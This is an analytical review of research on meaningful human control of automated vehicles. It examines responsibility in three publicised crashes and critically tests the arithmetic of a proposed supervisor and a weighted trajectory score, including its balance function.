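Calvert and colleagues first ask about tracking, or whether the vehicle and driver together acted on some human's reasons. They conclude that tracking failed in all three crashes, because a car about to hit something ought to brake or swerve on moral, social and legal grounds, and none of the cars did so adequately. They later allow that the cars might in some sense have tracked their drivers, presumably because such cars stop when the driver brakes. This concession has little effect on their argument, which is mostly about tracing.

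Calvert and colleagues consider three kinds of agent who might meet both parts of the tracing condition:

| Agent | Understands what the system can do | Recognises own responsibility | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Doubtful | Ought to | Fails tracing |
| Designers and manufacturer | Yes | Only to a limited extent | Fail tracing |
| Approval authorities | No assessment | No assessment | Possible bearers of responsibility |

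Calvert and colleagues count know-how as part of a driver's understanding. A driver might have read every warning in the manual and still be unable to follow them. In the studies they cite, people who only monitor a machine lose awareness of the situation around them, take longer to react, and sometimes react incoherently. If the car suddenly hands back control in an emergency, many drivers cannot respond properly in time. Calvert and colleagues attribute this to how human cognition works, not simply to carelessness. The NTSB agrees that people are poor at monitoring automation and cites research going back to 1993.

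This is good evidence about drivers in general. It fits the Florida driver well, but the Uber operator less well. Her attention would probably have drifted even if she had tried to watch the road, but she did not look at her phone because of a cognitive limit. Supervising the prototype was her job, though, so Uber decided how to train her, how to organise her work and whether anyone checked on her. No employer does this for a private Tesla owner, and Calvert and colleagues' analysis does not separate the two situations.

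Calvert and colleagues did not know the inner workings of the cars, but they reason that manufacturers must understand the limits of their systems because they publish them. Tesla's manual warned that unforeseen circumstances could impair the system and told drivers to be ready to act immediately. Calvert and colleagues say that many companies, though not all, have used such disclaimers to shield themselves from legal and moral consequences. They infer that the designers only partly recognise their moral responsibility for what the cars do.

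A disclaimer is ambiguous evidence for that inference, since a company may write one because it understands that others could hold it responsible and wants to prevent this. Tracing, as Calvert and colleagues define it, requires people to understand that they could be blamed, and a manufacturer's lawyers plainly do. The disclaimers show an unwillingness to accept responsibility, which is a different failing from not understanding it. This unwillingness still excludes the designers from responsibility in the sense that matters here, because people who ought to answer for the car's behaviour decline to do so.

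Tesla's actions after the Florida crash are more informative than its small print. In September 2016 it changed the software so that on fast roads the first warning came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three if the car was following another vehicle, instead of after one to five minutes. Three warnings now disabled automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Tesla could evidently use software to address driver inattention, but it did not confine Autopilot to the roads for which it was designed. Drivers could still switch it on wherever the lane markings were adequate. In March 2019 another partially automated Tesla collided with a semitrailer at a Florida intersection, killing one person, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

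Calvert and colleagues mention approval authorities only briefly. They think shielding by disclaimer belongs mainly to American-style legal systems. In many European countries, the 1968 Vienna Convention on road traffic provides much of the legal background, and national authorities approve vehicles before they go on sale. An authority that approves a design takes some part in it, so it might also be a candidate for tracing. Calvert and colleagues do not ask whether any authority understands the software it approves, or accepts that it may have to answer for that software. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that neither drivers nor designers satisfied tracing, which is narrower than the claim that nobody did.

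The Arizona case suggests that an American regulator would have struggled to qualify, because it could hardly understand what a system was able to do when companies did not have to give it even their own account of the system. At the time, companies testing automated vehicles could choose whether to submit safety self-assessments. After its investigation, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make these assessments mandatory, and NHTSA (2020) replied by letter the following March.

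### A gap that operational control conceals

In all three cases, the software had operational control, which is the direct control of steering and speed. If the software reaches its limits, operational control can pass to the driver, whether or not the driver is ready. On this view there is no gap in control, because the car always has a designated controller, even if that controller is unable to control it.

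Calvert and colleagues trace the gap to the limited abilities of the controllers. Engineers build a system for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain. Outside those conditions the car needs the driver, and a driver who has spent half an hour with little to do may be unable to help. Calvert and colleagues point out that a rule putting a person in charge does not ensure that the person is able to take control. In Florida, the car and driver were each meant to compensate for the other's weakness, but the car could not detect crossing traffic and the driver was not watching for it.

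They explain the control gap mainly by the failure of tracing, but a gap can open even when tracing holds, because tracing concerns people who may have done their part years before the moment when someone needs to take control. If a Tesla engineer had completely understood Autopilot's blind spot and accepted full responsibility for it, tracing would have held, but the engineer would not have been in the car to brake. Accountability could have prevented the crash only earlier, by giving the engineer a reason to restrict where Autopilot worked or to monitor the driver's eyes.

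Calvert and colleagues extend their conclusion to all cars at SAE levels 1 to 3. Three crashes can show how a control gap can arise, but not how often, and they cannot support a claim that broad, especially since the researchers chose them partly for their publicity. Crashes this severe are also unusual. In a study the researchers cite, there was one accident for every 42,017 miles of automated driving, and the vast majority happened at less than 10 mph and caused little or no structural damage. The researchers acknowledge that human drivers might not have avoided the three crashes either, and that a crash need not mean that anyone lost control. At level 1, the driver still handles either the steering or the speed, so the evidence about idle supervisors applies less directly.

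To close the gap, some researchers would never let drivers disengage from the physical task of driving, and others would skip the levels of automation that depend on an immediate human response. After the Florida crash, the NTSB instead asked manufacturers to build in safeguards that stop drivers from using a system outside its intended conditions. Such safeguards would have prevented the use of Autopilot on the road near Williston and required no more attention from the driver.

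### Who has answered for such crashes

Courts have had to assign responsibility whether or not anyone satisfied the tracing condition. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had faulted Uber's practices as well as her conduct, but only she faced a criminal penalty.

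Civil juries have been able to divide responsibility more finely. Juries sided with Tesla in two California trials in 2023 over other crashes. In August 2025, however, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla, which faced a bill of about $243 million, including punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

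The Miami verdict shows that a warning to stay attentive does not always protect a manufacturer from liability, but not that the driver or the company had meaningful human control before the crash. A jury can divide the damages between a driver who was not watching and a company that did too little to account for inattention, even though neither was in a position to stop the car.

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes this difference as one between nominal liability and real responsibility. A rule may make a particular person accountable, but if that person could not have prevented the harm, the underlying problem is likely to persist. The paper reports on a workshop with 11 experts from universities, applied research, industry and government. The participants thought drivers' control of cars at levels 2 and 3 was often not meaningful.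 Drivers misunderstand their supervisory role, overestimate what the car can do, and sometimes do not know whether it is in automated mode. The participants considered it unrealistic and potentially dangerous to expect a level 3 driver to step in when needed.

The participants traced much of this to people other than the driver. Manufacturers overstate what their systems can do, under pressure from competitors and customers. Regulators interpret vague policies in different ways, and driving tests still examine people on conventional cars. The participants proposed assessing drivers continually and giving vehicles a safety certificate that accounts for each software update, since an update can change how a car behaves after an authority has approved it. They also wanted more redundancy, so that a failure by either the software or the driver alone would not cause a crash.

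Most of the diagnosis matches what Calvert and colleagues wrote five years earlier, which suggests that the problem had not gone away. The match is not strong independent confirmation, because the workshop was small and opened with a presentation on meaningful human control, and Calvert is an author of both papers. Calvert and Zgonnikov's newer argument is that policymakers, manufacturers, road authorities and the road users around an automated car, as well as its driver, all need ways to influence its behaviour and to take appropriate responsibility for it.

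### Where the warning about exclusion comes from

That demand is close to an idea that later researchers attribute to older papers. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) propose a score that gives each human agent a weight. They cite the paper on the three crashes for the claim that meaningful human control is compromised if any relevant reason is "structurally ignored", for example because an agent's weight is zero. They also say that their method addresses concerns about "agent exclusion" in that paper and in the one by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio.

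Each of the cited papers supports part of the concern, but neither states it in those words or discusses weights. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that a car should track some reasons of other people in society as well as the driver's. That is a much weaker requirement than giving every agent a share of influence in every decision.

Calvert and colleagues' main finding concerns responsibility. They argue that drivers lack the capacity to supervise and that designers avoid answering for the result, so neither group meets the tracing condition. A weight in a score belongs to the tracking condition, since it sets how much an agent's reasons affect what the car does. A larger weight would not have made the Florida driver notice the lorry or Tesla's designers accept blame. The paper's test for tracking is also too weak to support the citation. It requires only that the system acted on *some* human's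 reasons, so a car that served its owner and ignored everyone else could pass.

The principle is easier to defend than the citation. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant agents, so a system in which one of those reasons can never make a difference fails by definition. Suryana and colleagues could have derived the principle directly from this condition. Calvert is also an author of their paper, so the wording may reflect how he now reads the earlier work. However, the derivation depends on the word "relevant", so it does not protect an agent whom the designers have not thought to include.

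The Arizona crash illustrates this better than anything in the two cited papers. Uber's engineers left people who cross away from a crosswalk out of the design, so there was no entry for Herzberg to which anyone could have assigned even a weight of zero.

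## How the weighted score works

Engineers have to express people's reasons as numbers before they can weight them. Calvert and Mecacci (2020) made an early attempt in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, using the example of a car that needs room to pass a cyclist. They treated tracking as a sum over reasons, and the weighted score that Suryana and colleagues proposed in 2025 keeps that basic form.

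### Adding reasons together

In Calvert and Mecacci's simulation, a self-driving car on an urban street comes up behind a cyclist who weaves a little from side to side. It has to decide when to overtake. Two human reasons bear on the decision:

Tracking = safety reason + duration reason

The safety reason is the general moral intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe. Its score runs from 0 to 1, rising with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line and falling with speed. The duration reason is the driver's wish for a short journey, and its score falls the longer the car takes to pass the cyclist. Calvert and Mecacci add a score for tracing, calculated by multiplying knowledge by capacity, to reach a total for meaningful human control.

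The test consisted of 200 encounters between a car and a cyclist. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second, and the car, which preferred to travel at 12 metres per second, had a minute to get past. Once the car began to overtake, it carried on whatever the cyclist did. If the cyclist swerved into its path, the program recorded a bad experience and made the car leave slightly more room in future. Over the 200 encounters, these conflicts became rarer, the car passed sooner and the total score rose.

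Part of that rise was certain in advance, because the formula for knowledge goes up with every encounter, good or bad. The printed safety formula also can't be exactly the one that produced the results. It adds the logarithms of two distances, each divided by the car's speed. The simulation allows only 1.2 metres of free width, so at 12 metres per second both logarithms are negative and the safety score stays at zero. Under the printed decision rule, the car would then never overtake. Presumably the simulation scaled its quantities differently.

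Calvert and Mecacci offer this method as a demonstration and acknowledge that they simply chose much of it. They call adding the scores and weighting them equally arbitrary, and say there is no evidence for or against doing so. They left out social norms, moral standards and the law as too complex. They also think meaningful human control has no absolute scale, so a total is useful mainly for comparisons, such as whether a system has more of it than before.

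Because the scores are added together, a high score for one reason can make up for a low score for another. For example, the speed of a pass can offset the fright it gives the cyclist. The cyclist also has no score of her own in this model, since the safety reason belongs to people in general. The total therefore doesn't show how well the car treated her.

### A separate alarm for each agent

Suryana and colleagues gave the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker one score each. They published the method in *A Human Reasons-based Supervision Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2025), which is also the third chapter of Suryana's dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026).

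The simulated car has a planner that searches for a path and a controller that steers and accelerates along it. The new part is a supervisor, a program that calculates the three scores at every time step and calls for a new path when any of them drops too low:

Replan if *R*ᵢ < *τ*ᵢ for any agent *i*

Here *R*ᵢ is the agent's reason score, from 0 for complete dissatisfaction to 1 for full satisfaction, and *τ*ᵢ is a threshold, which Suryana and colleagues set at 0.7 for all three agents.

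Each score stays at 1 until the car crosses a limit and then decays exponentially. In the table, *x* is the distance in metres the car has strayed over the centre line, *d* is its distance in metres from the cyclist, and *t* is the total time in seconds it has spent within the stated distance of her.

| Agent | Reason | Score is 1 while | Score otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Cars keep to their lane | The car is on its own side of the line | *e*^(−0.2*x*) |
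| Driver | Arrive quickly | *t* (within 12 m) is under 10 s, or *d* is over 12 m | *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 10)) |
| Cyclist: safety | Enough distance | *d* is over 8 m | *e*^(−0.2(8 − *d*)) |
| Cyclist: comfort | No long close following | *t* (within 8 m) is under 5 s, or *d* is over 8 m | *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 5)) |

The cyclist's overall score is her safety score multiplied by her comfort score. If a car has been 4 metres behind her for 10 seconds, her safety score is 0.45, her comfort score is 0.37 and her overall score is 0.17. Because the scores are multiplied, a good score on one can't fully make up for a bad score on the other, as it could if the scores were added.

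The supervision paper and the dissertation's third chapter print the safety formula with its sign reversed, which would make the cyclist's satisfaction rise above 1 as the car got closer. The table uses the correct formula from the later work on the weighted score.

Suryana and colleagues take the limits from empirical studies of cyclists and drivers. Their argument for the exponential shape is looser. Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and Suryana and colleagues infer that perceived risk changes rapidly once a limit is crossed. They describe the constant 0.2 as adjustable.

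Because all the formulas use that constant, three different changes each lower a score by about 18%: the car straying one metre further over the centre line lowers the policymaker's score, one more second of waiting lowers an impatient driver's, and the car moving a metre closer to the cyclist, once it is within her 8 metres, lowers her safety score. The formulas therefore determine how lane discipline, time and personal space trade off before anyone assigns a weight. A car entirely in the oncoming lane, 3.5 metres over the line, still scores 0.50 with the policymaker.

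### Thirty-five seconds or eighteen

Suryana and colleagues compared runs with and without the supervisor on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed high throughout. The driver's score began to fall about 10 seconds in and was near zero by the end. The cyclist's score went up and down with the gap between the car and the cyclist, but also declined over time.

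With the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist in the same way for 11 seconds. At 11.5 seconds the driver's score fell below 0.7 and the planner produced a new path. The car briefly crossed into the other lane, overtook the cyclist, and reached the goal after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the pass, and all the scores then returned to 1.

The simulation's inputs mostly determined when the alarm went off. With a patience limit of 10 seconds and a constant of 0.2, the driver's score reaches 0.7 after 11.8 seconds of close following. This is slightly later than the reported alarm, but the difference is small enough that it could come from rounding or from how the program counts time. A simple timer that let the car overtake after 11.5 seconds would have produced the same drive. The experiment shows that the supervisor can work alongside an existing planner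 and controller without major changes to either, but not that monitoring three agents' reasons leads to better decisions than a timer would.

The supervisor did not decide to overtake either. The planner normally treats the forbidden lane much like an obstacle by giving it a very high penalty. After an alarm, it can temporarily lower that penalty, which makes a path through the lane available. This response suits an impatient driver, but it would have been wrong if the policymaker's score had set off the alarm because the car was already over the line. Suryana and colleagues leave the choice of response outside the scope of the paper and acknowledge that the alarm does not resolve conflicts between reasons.

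The problem as stated is also stricter than the solution. It requires the car to find the best path on which every agent's score stays at or above the threshold. No overtaking path on a narrow road can do that, because the formula puts the cyclist's score below 0.7 at any distance under about 6.2 metres. The threshold can therefore trigger an alarm, but it can't guarantee that every score stays at or above it. Taken literally, the rule would trigger the alarm again in the middle of the pass, when a change of plan might be most dangerous.

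Suryana and colleagues recognise that the threshold must be set carefully, because the car stays in a poor situation for longer if the threshold is too low and keeps replanning if it is too high. A threshold also can't capture how a human driver judges whether it is safe to pass with a car approaching or on a hilly road with poor visibility. To choose between several possible paths, a car needs some way to compare them.

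### From separate moments to one number

Suryana and colleagues first described this comparison, the weighted score, in the preprint *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* and published it as *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025). The fourth chapter of Suryana's dissertation builds on the published paper. A trajectory here is a planned series of positions and speeds for the next stretch of driving. Calculating the score for each trajectory takes five steps.

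**Moments.** For agent *i* and reason *j*, a function gives a score between 0 and 1 at each time step *t*. It depends on what the car is doing and on where everyone around it is:

*f*ᵢⱼ(*t*), between 0 and 1

**Trajectory.** The method averages those scores over all the time steps, numbered from 0 to *p*:

*F*ᵢⱼ = [*f*ᵢⱼ(0) + *f*ᵢⱼ(1) + … + *f*ᵢⱼ(*p*)] / (*p* + 1)

**Reasons within an agent.** A cyclist may care about both safety and comfort, and about one more than the other. Each of her reasons has a weight *α*ᵢⱼ, and her weights add up to 1. Her score for the trajectory is the weighted sum:

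*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ

**Agents.** Each agent has a weight *w*ᵢ, and these weights also add up to 1. Another weighted sum gives the score before any correction for balance:

*U* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *S*ᵢ

**Balance.** Finally, the method multiplies the result by the balance function *B*, which is 1 when all agents have equal weights and falls towards 0 as the weights become more unequal:

*S* = *B* × *U*

The trajectory with the highest *S* is the one that best matches the agents' reasons. In an invented example, overtaking scores 0.9 for the policymaker, 0.9 for the driver and 0.6 for the cyclist, while staying behind scores 1, 0.2 and 0.5. With equal weights, *B* is 1, and overtaking has the higher *S*, 0.80 against 0.57. If the policymaker's weight rises and the other two agents share the rest equally, the car still overtakes until that weight reaches 0.8, and stays behind when it is any higher.

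The averaging step matters as much as the weights. Suppose that a pass takes ten seconds and the cyclist's score is 0.25 for the two seconds in which the car is beside her and 1 for the other eight. Her average is 0.85. If the car instead keeps a distance that gives her a steady 0.8, her average is lower, so the method ranks a pass with two alarming seconds above one that is slightly uncomfortable throughout. Scoring each pass by its worst moment would reverse that ranking. Suryana's dissertation presents the plain average as one of several options designers can choose from, but the preprint does not mention this choice.

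### Checking the balance function

The balance function compares each agent's weight *w*ᵢ with an ideal weight *u*ᵢ. The ideal is normally an equal share, so for three agents each *u*ᵢ is 1/3. For *n* agents, the formula is:

*B* = [1 − √((1/*n*) Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ)²) / √(Σᵢ *u*ᵢ²)] × minᵢ (*w*ᵢ / *u*ᵢ)

The part in square brackets measures how close the weights are to the ideal overall. It takes the typical difference between actual and ideal weights (the root mean square), divides it by the size of the ideal weights taken together, and subtracts the result from 1. The last part divides the worst-off agent's weight by the ideal weight, so it is 0 if any agent has a weight of zero.

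Only the last part can bring *B* down to zero. If two of three agents have half the weight each and the third has none, the part in brackets is still 0.59. Even if one agent has all the weight, it is 0.18.

Suryana and colleagues give an example in which the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the policymaker and cyclist have 0.2 each. They report that *B* is 0.487. The formula that they print gives a different answer:

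| Step | Formula as printed | Without the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square difference from 1/3 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Divided by √(Σ *u*ᵢ²), which is 0.577 | 0.327 | Not applied |
| 1 minus the result | 0.673 | 0.811 |
| Smallest weight divided by ideal weight | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| *B* | **0.404** | **0.487** |

Leaving out the denominator, √(Σ *u*ᵢ²), gives the reported figure of 0.487. The preprint and the dissertation both print this figure alongside a formula that includes the denominator, so either the formula or the example must be out of date. It is unclear which version produced the published graphs. All other values of *B* given here follow the formula as printed.

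The choice of version doesn't affect which trajectory scores highest. For any given set of weights, *B* is the same for every trajectory, so as long as it is above zero it scales all the totals equally. The version does affect how steeply the totals fall when weights are unequal. Under the printed formula, even a moderate preference lowers them substantially. If one agent has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each, *B* is 0.60, so every trajectory loses 40% of its score even though the driving is the same. Comparing totals calculated with different sets of weights therefore doesn't show whether the car drives better or worse.

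### Four ways to deal with a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues tried out the method on a simulated rural road with two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, and a speed limit of 30 km/h. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. They adapted the scenario from the Tesla drive, but the preprint gives two accounts of that drive. In one, a human driver eventually intervenes and overtakes. In the other, the Tesla stays behind the cyclist while the driver of a car ahead illegally overtakes. The first would be better evidence that the Tesla's driver disagreed with the car's behaviour.

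The three agents have the same reasons as in the supervision experiment, one each, so the weights within agents play no part. The reason functions also have the same form and the same constant of 0.2, but Suryana and colleagues do not restate the limits in metres and seconds. They start the comparison once a score has fallen below 0.7, so the weighted score takes over where the alarm leaves off. The planner then offers four trajectories:

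| Trajectory | What the car does | Whose reasons it favours, according to Suryana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small gap | Overtakes with minimal clearance | Driver |
| 2. Medium gap | Overtakes with more clearance | A balance, with moderate concern for the policymaker |
| 3. Large gap | Overtakes with wide clearance, far into the other lane | Cyclist; least concern for the policymaker |
| 4. Following | Stays behind | Policymaker |

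The preprint and Suryana's dissertation differ slightly on who benefits and who loses. In the preprint, the large-gap trajectory favours both the driver and the cyclist, and following neglects both. In the dissertation, Suryana mentions only the cyclist as benefiting from the large gap and only the driver as losing from following. The preprint's description of following fits the reason functions better, because under those functions the cyclist also loses when a car stays close behind her for a long time.

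With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and following scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues conclude that, in this situation, the small-gap overtake satisfies the tracking condition across agents better than following does.

Ranking overtaking above following is plausible, since most of the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed also preferred to overtake. It is much harder to accept that the car should leave the cyclist as little room as possible. The other lane was empty, so a wider pass would have endangered nobody and inconvenienced the driver only slightly. Equal weights still led to the trajectory that the researchers themselves describe as showing limited concern for the cyclist.

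The reason functions suggest an explanation. If the cyclist's limit is still 8 metres, every possible pass on a road 7 metres wide counts as too close, and the score hardly distinguishes a tight pass from a generous one. A car one metre away gives her a safety score of 0.25, and a car two metres away gives her 0.30. If the car makes this extra room by moving from one metre over the centre line to two, the policymaker's score drops from 0.82 to 0.67. This drop is larger than the cyclist's gain, so with equal weights the extra metre lowers the total for as long as the car is beside her. An 8-metre limit makes sense for a car following a cyclist, but it is a poor measure of how much room a car should leave when passing one.

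Suryana and colleagues then varied the weights. The method selected the small-gap overtake when the driver had a large weight, the large-gap overtake when the cyclist did, and following when the policymaker did. Near the boundaries between these ranges of weights, a small change switched the selected trajectory. When any agent had a weight of zero, all four trajectories had the same total, so the method could not rank them. Suryana and colleagues take the sudden switches as a sign of how ethically sensitive such decisions are, and as a reason to be open about priorities.

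Some of this pattern was built in. The four trajectories were chosen to represent different priorities, so a heavy weight on the policymaker predictably selects the trajectory meant for the policymaker. Sudden switches are also expected from any method that picks the highest of several totals. As the weights change gradually, so do the totals, until one overtakes another and the car changes trajectory. In the invented example above, the car passes the cyclist at a policymaker's weight of 0.79 and stays behind her at 0.81, but the two options score almost the same at both weights. A switch of this kind reflects only a small difference in score, but the change of manoeuvre matters a great deal to the cyclist.

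The medium-gap overtake is not on this list of winners. Suryana and colleagues designed it as the compromise, but they name no weights that make it the sole best choice. Weighted sums often have this effect. If a compromise scores about halfway between two extremes for every agent, its total always lies between theirs, so one of the extremes wins whatever the weights are. A compromise can win only if it scores above the halfway point for each agent. Balanced weights may therefore not produce balanced driving.

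The results show that the calculation responds to weights, as Suryana and colleagues set out to demonstrate. They are weak evidence about which manoeuvre a real car should choose, because they come from one simulated road, one cyclist and four trajectories. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is simple and that it omits, among other things, dense traffic and negotiation between several road users.

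### The case for using it

Suryana and colleagues' main argument for the method is that it makes trade-offs visible. Other researchers have built ethical principles into the software that plans a car's path, but critics say it is hard to tell how they chose the principles or what happens when two conflict. With a weighted score, an engineer can see how much worse a trajectory did for the policymaker and how much better it did for the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues also think the weights indirectly reflect ethical theories. A large weight for the policymaker resembles the view that rules bind people whatever the outcome, while large weights for safety and comfort resemble the view that outcomes are what matter.

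"Meaningful human control of automated vehicles and the exclusion of human agents" suggests reading the score in two directions. An engineer can start from the weights and check whether the car's choices match its designers' stated priorities, and an investigator can start from a choice and work out which weights might have led to it. The second use is limited because a range of weights leads to the same trajectory. An investigator could not tell from a single small-gap overtake whether the designers had favoured the driver or treated everyone equally. Many decisions in different situations would narrow the range, provided the investigator already had the reason functions and the list of trajectories the car rejected.

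A second advantage is that engineers could add the score to almost any planner without rebuilding the rest of the system. It needs only a set of candidate trajectories, so it could work with conventional software, in which separate modules handle perception, planning and control, or with a single neural network trained to do the whole task. However, the vehicle would still be limited to the trajectories the planner proposes, and if all of them pass too close to the cyclist, even the one with the best score will too.

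Suryana and colleagues propose that an approval authority could also use the score to check whether a car's planned behaviour meets ethical expectations such as fairness and accountability, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. This would be a real improvement on the voluntary self-assessments used at the time of the Arizona crash. The authority would still have to examine the reason functions, because the weights alone don't show how much each action changes the score. In the overtaking example the weights are equal, but leaving a cyclist more room barely raises the score.

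The highest-scoring trajectory breaks the law. Suryana and colleagues say this reveals a tension between legal compliance and the other concerns being weighed, and that the method does not endorse law-breaking. They compare it to a driver who mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle through, which is technically illegal but arguably serves the common good. They acknowledge that the public expects automated cars to obey the law strictly, and say that designers who agree can give the policymaker more weight. They do not say which weights would be appropriate.

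This defence works as long as the score is only used to examine decisions. The preprint mostly presents it as a tool for evaluating what a planner has produced. In the dissertation, Suryana says that the selection serves only for evaluation and comparison, but he also describes how the method would work in a car, where the planner would pick the trajectory with the highest score and pass it to the controller to carry out. In a car built that way, the score would both reveal a tension between the law and the driver's patience and resolve it in the driver's favour, sending the car across the double line.

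## Does the balance function keep everyone in?

The balance function makes the total weighted score zero if any agent's weight is zero, and it is the part of the score that deals directly with exclusion. Suryana and colleagues argue that it prevents any agent from being completely marginalised and so helps keep the car responsive to human reasons, but they do not test whether anyone fares better when a car uses it.

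A small invented example is enough to test this. A car behind a cyclist has two possible trajectories. Trajectory A passes close to her and barely crosses the centre line, while trajectory B is slower and wider.

| Trajectory | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suryana and colleagues do not discuss this example or the conclusions it leads to, but the calculations use their printed formula.

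### Why it cannot change the car's choice

The balance function multiplies every trajectory's total by the same number, so it doesn't change which trajectory wins unless it is zero. Suppose the designers give the cyclist a weight of 0.001 and split the rest equally between the policymaker and the driver. Without the balance function, trajectory A scores 0.899 and B scores 0.600. The function is about 0.0018 for these weights, so the totals become 0.0016 and 0.0011, and the car still takes A.

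The formula includes the cyclist, but even raising her score from 0 to 1 would change the uncorrected total by only 0.001. Her reasons could affect the choice only if the other two agents' scores were almost equal. A car with these weights effectively excludes her from tracking, and the tiny totals don't prevent this.

If the cyclist's weight is exactly zero, every total is zero, as in the overtaking simulation. An engineer who saw this would know that something was wrong with the weights, but the cyclist's weight would still be zero and the moving car would still have to do something. Many standard programming routines pick the first of several equal values, so a car that relied on one would take whichever trajectory its planner listed first. In the order Suryana and colleagues use, that is the small-gap overtake. A designer could tell the car to keep following whenever the totals are equal,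 but this would be a separate safety rule.

Suryana and colleagues say that changing the weights may not always change the decision, and that designers must sometimes update the balance function too, for example to favour strict compliance with the law. Under their own formula, updating the balance function can't change the decision. Suppose designers give the policymaker a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, and make these weights the new ideal. The balance function rises from 0.40 to 1, and every trajectory's total rises in the same proportion, so their order stays the same.

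The possibility of an update also shows that the function guarantees little. It favours whatever distribution the designers call ideal, which is usually equal shares but need not be. If they set the cyclist's ideal share at 0.01, they could give her a weight of 0.01 without penalty.

### When someone is choosing the weights

The function does have an effect when the weights can be chosen. Suppose a manufacturer wants its car to take trajectory A and can pick the weights that make A look best. The table shows what happens as the cyclist's weight changes and the other two agents share the rest equally.

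| Cyclist's weight | A before correction | Balance function | A, final | B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.740 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.301 |
| 1/3 | 0.633 | 1 | 0.633 | 0.600 |
| 0.4 | 0.580 | 0.827 | 0.479 | 0.496 |

Without the balance function, the manufacturer could report its highest total, 0.9, by ignoring the cyclist altogether. With it, A's total is highest when the weights are equal. The function therefore removes one incentive to reduce the weight of someone the car treats badly. This could help an authority that compares scores from several manufacturers, or engineers who let a program search for the weights.

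However, the function favours equal weights, which do not guarantee decent treatment. In the last row, the cyclist has enough weight for B to win, but B's total is only 0.496, well below the 0.633 that A gets with equal weights. Anyone who judged weightings by the best total they produce would go back to equal weights, and the car would squeeze past the cyclist. The formula penalises extra weight for the most vulnerable person in the same way as any other inequality. Designers could avoid the penalty by declaring 0.4 to be the cyclist's ideal share, but they would then be deciding how much she should count before using the function.

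### How one agent's gain covers another's loss

Equal weights lead to A because a weighted sum lets a gain for one agent make up for a loss to another. If the cyclist's weight is *w* and the others share the rest equally, the totals before correction are:

A = 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.1*w* = 0.9 − 0.8*w*

B = 0.6

B wins only when *w* is more than 0.375, slightly above an equal share. A small adjustment would therefore be enough for this pair of trajectories, but other pairs would need other weights. No weight below 1 for the cyclist can protect her in every case.

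With equal weights, the cyclist also has less influence over the result than the narrow margin suggests. The policymaker and the driver each gain 0.3 from A, enough together to offset a loss of 0.6 to her. Her score under B is 0.6, so A wins as long as her score under A is above zero. However frightening the close pass was, her fear could at most produce a tie, so even with perfect balance one of her most important reasons makes no difference to what the car does. She could tip the choice only if her score under B were above 0.7.

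Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, makes a similar point about accident statistics. A system that minimises the total number of crashes may do so by moving risk from the people inside vehicles to vulnerable road users outside them, and the total doesn't show who now bears the risk. Hölzer is discussing crashes rather than everyday comfort, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

### One bad second in twenty

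Averaging over time similarly hides a loss within a single agent's score. If the cyclist scores 0.25 for one second and a perfect 1 for the other nineteen, the average is still about 0.96.

The figure also depends on the length of the plan. With the same frightening second, a five-second plan averages 0.85 and a one-minute plan averages 0.99. The average rises because the longer plan includes more time when the car is nowhere near the cyclist, even though nothing has changed for her.

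Suryana mentions one alternative, a cost that accumulates over the trajectory. This cost would not shrink as the plan gets longer, but it would still treat one second at 0.25 as no worse than fifteen seconds at 0.95, since each adds up to a loss of 0.75.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a trajectory's risk to each road user as the highest risk that person faces at any point along it. They use the maximum because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent, so adding them up would be wrong. This also prevents a long safe stretch from hiding a short dangerous one. However, a single faulty sensor reading can decide the result. The maximum also ignores duration, so staying dangerously close to someone for ten seconds counts as no riskier than being equally close for a moment.

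### People and reasons missing from the list

This assumes that the cyclist is on the list of agents. If the designers list her but give her a weight of zero, the total for A is zero. If they leave her off the list, the policymaker and the driver each have half the weight, the balance function is 1, and the total for A is 0.9. Leaving her out therefore gives a much better total than listing her with no weight, although the car passes her in the same way. A balance function would have shown no problem with Uber's test car, whose designers had left out people like Elaine Herzberg.

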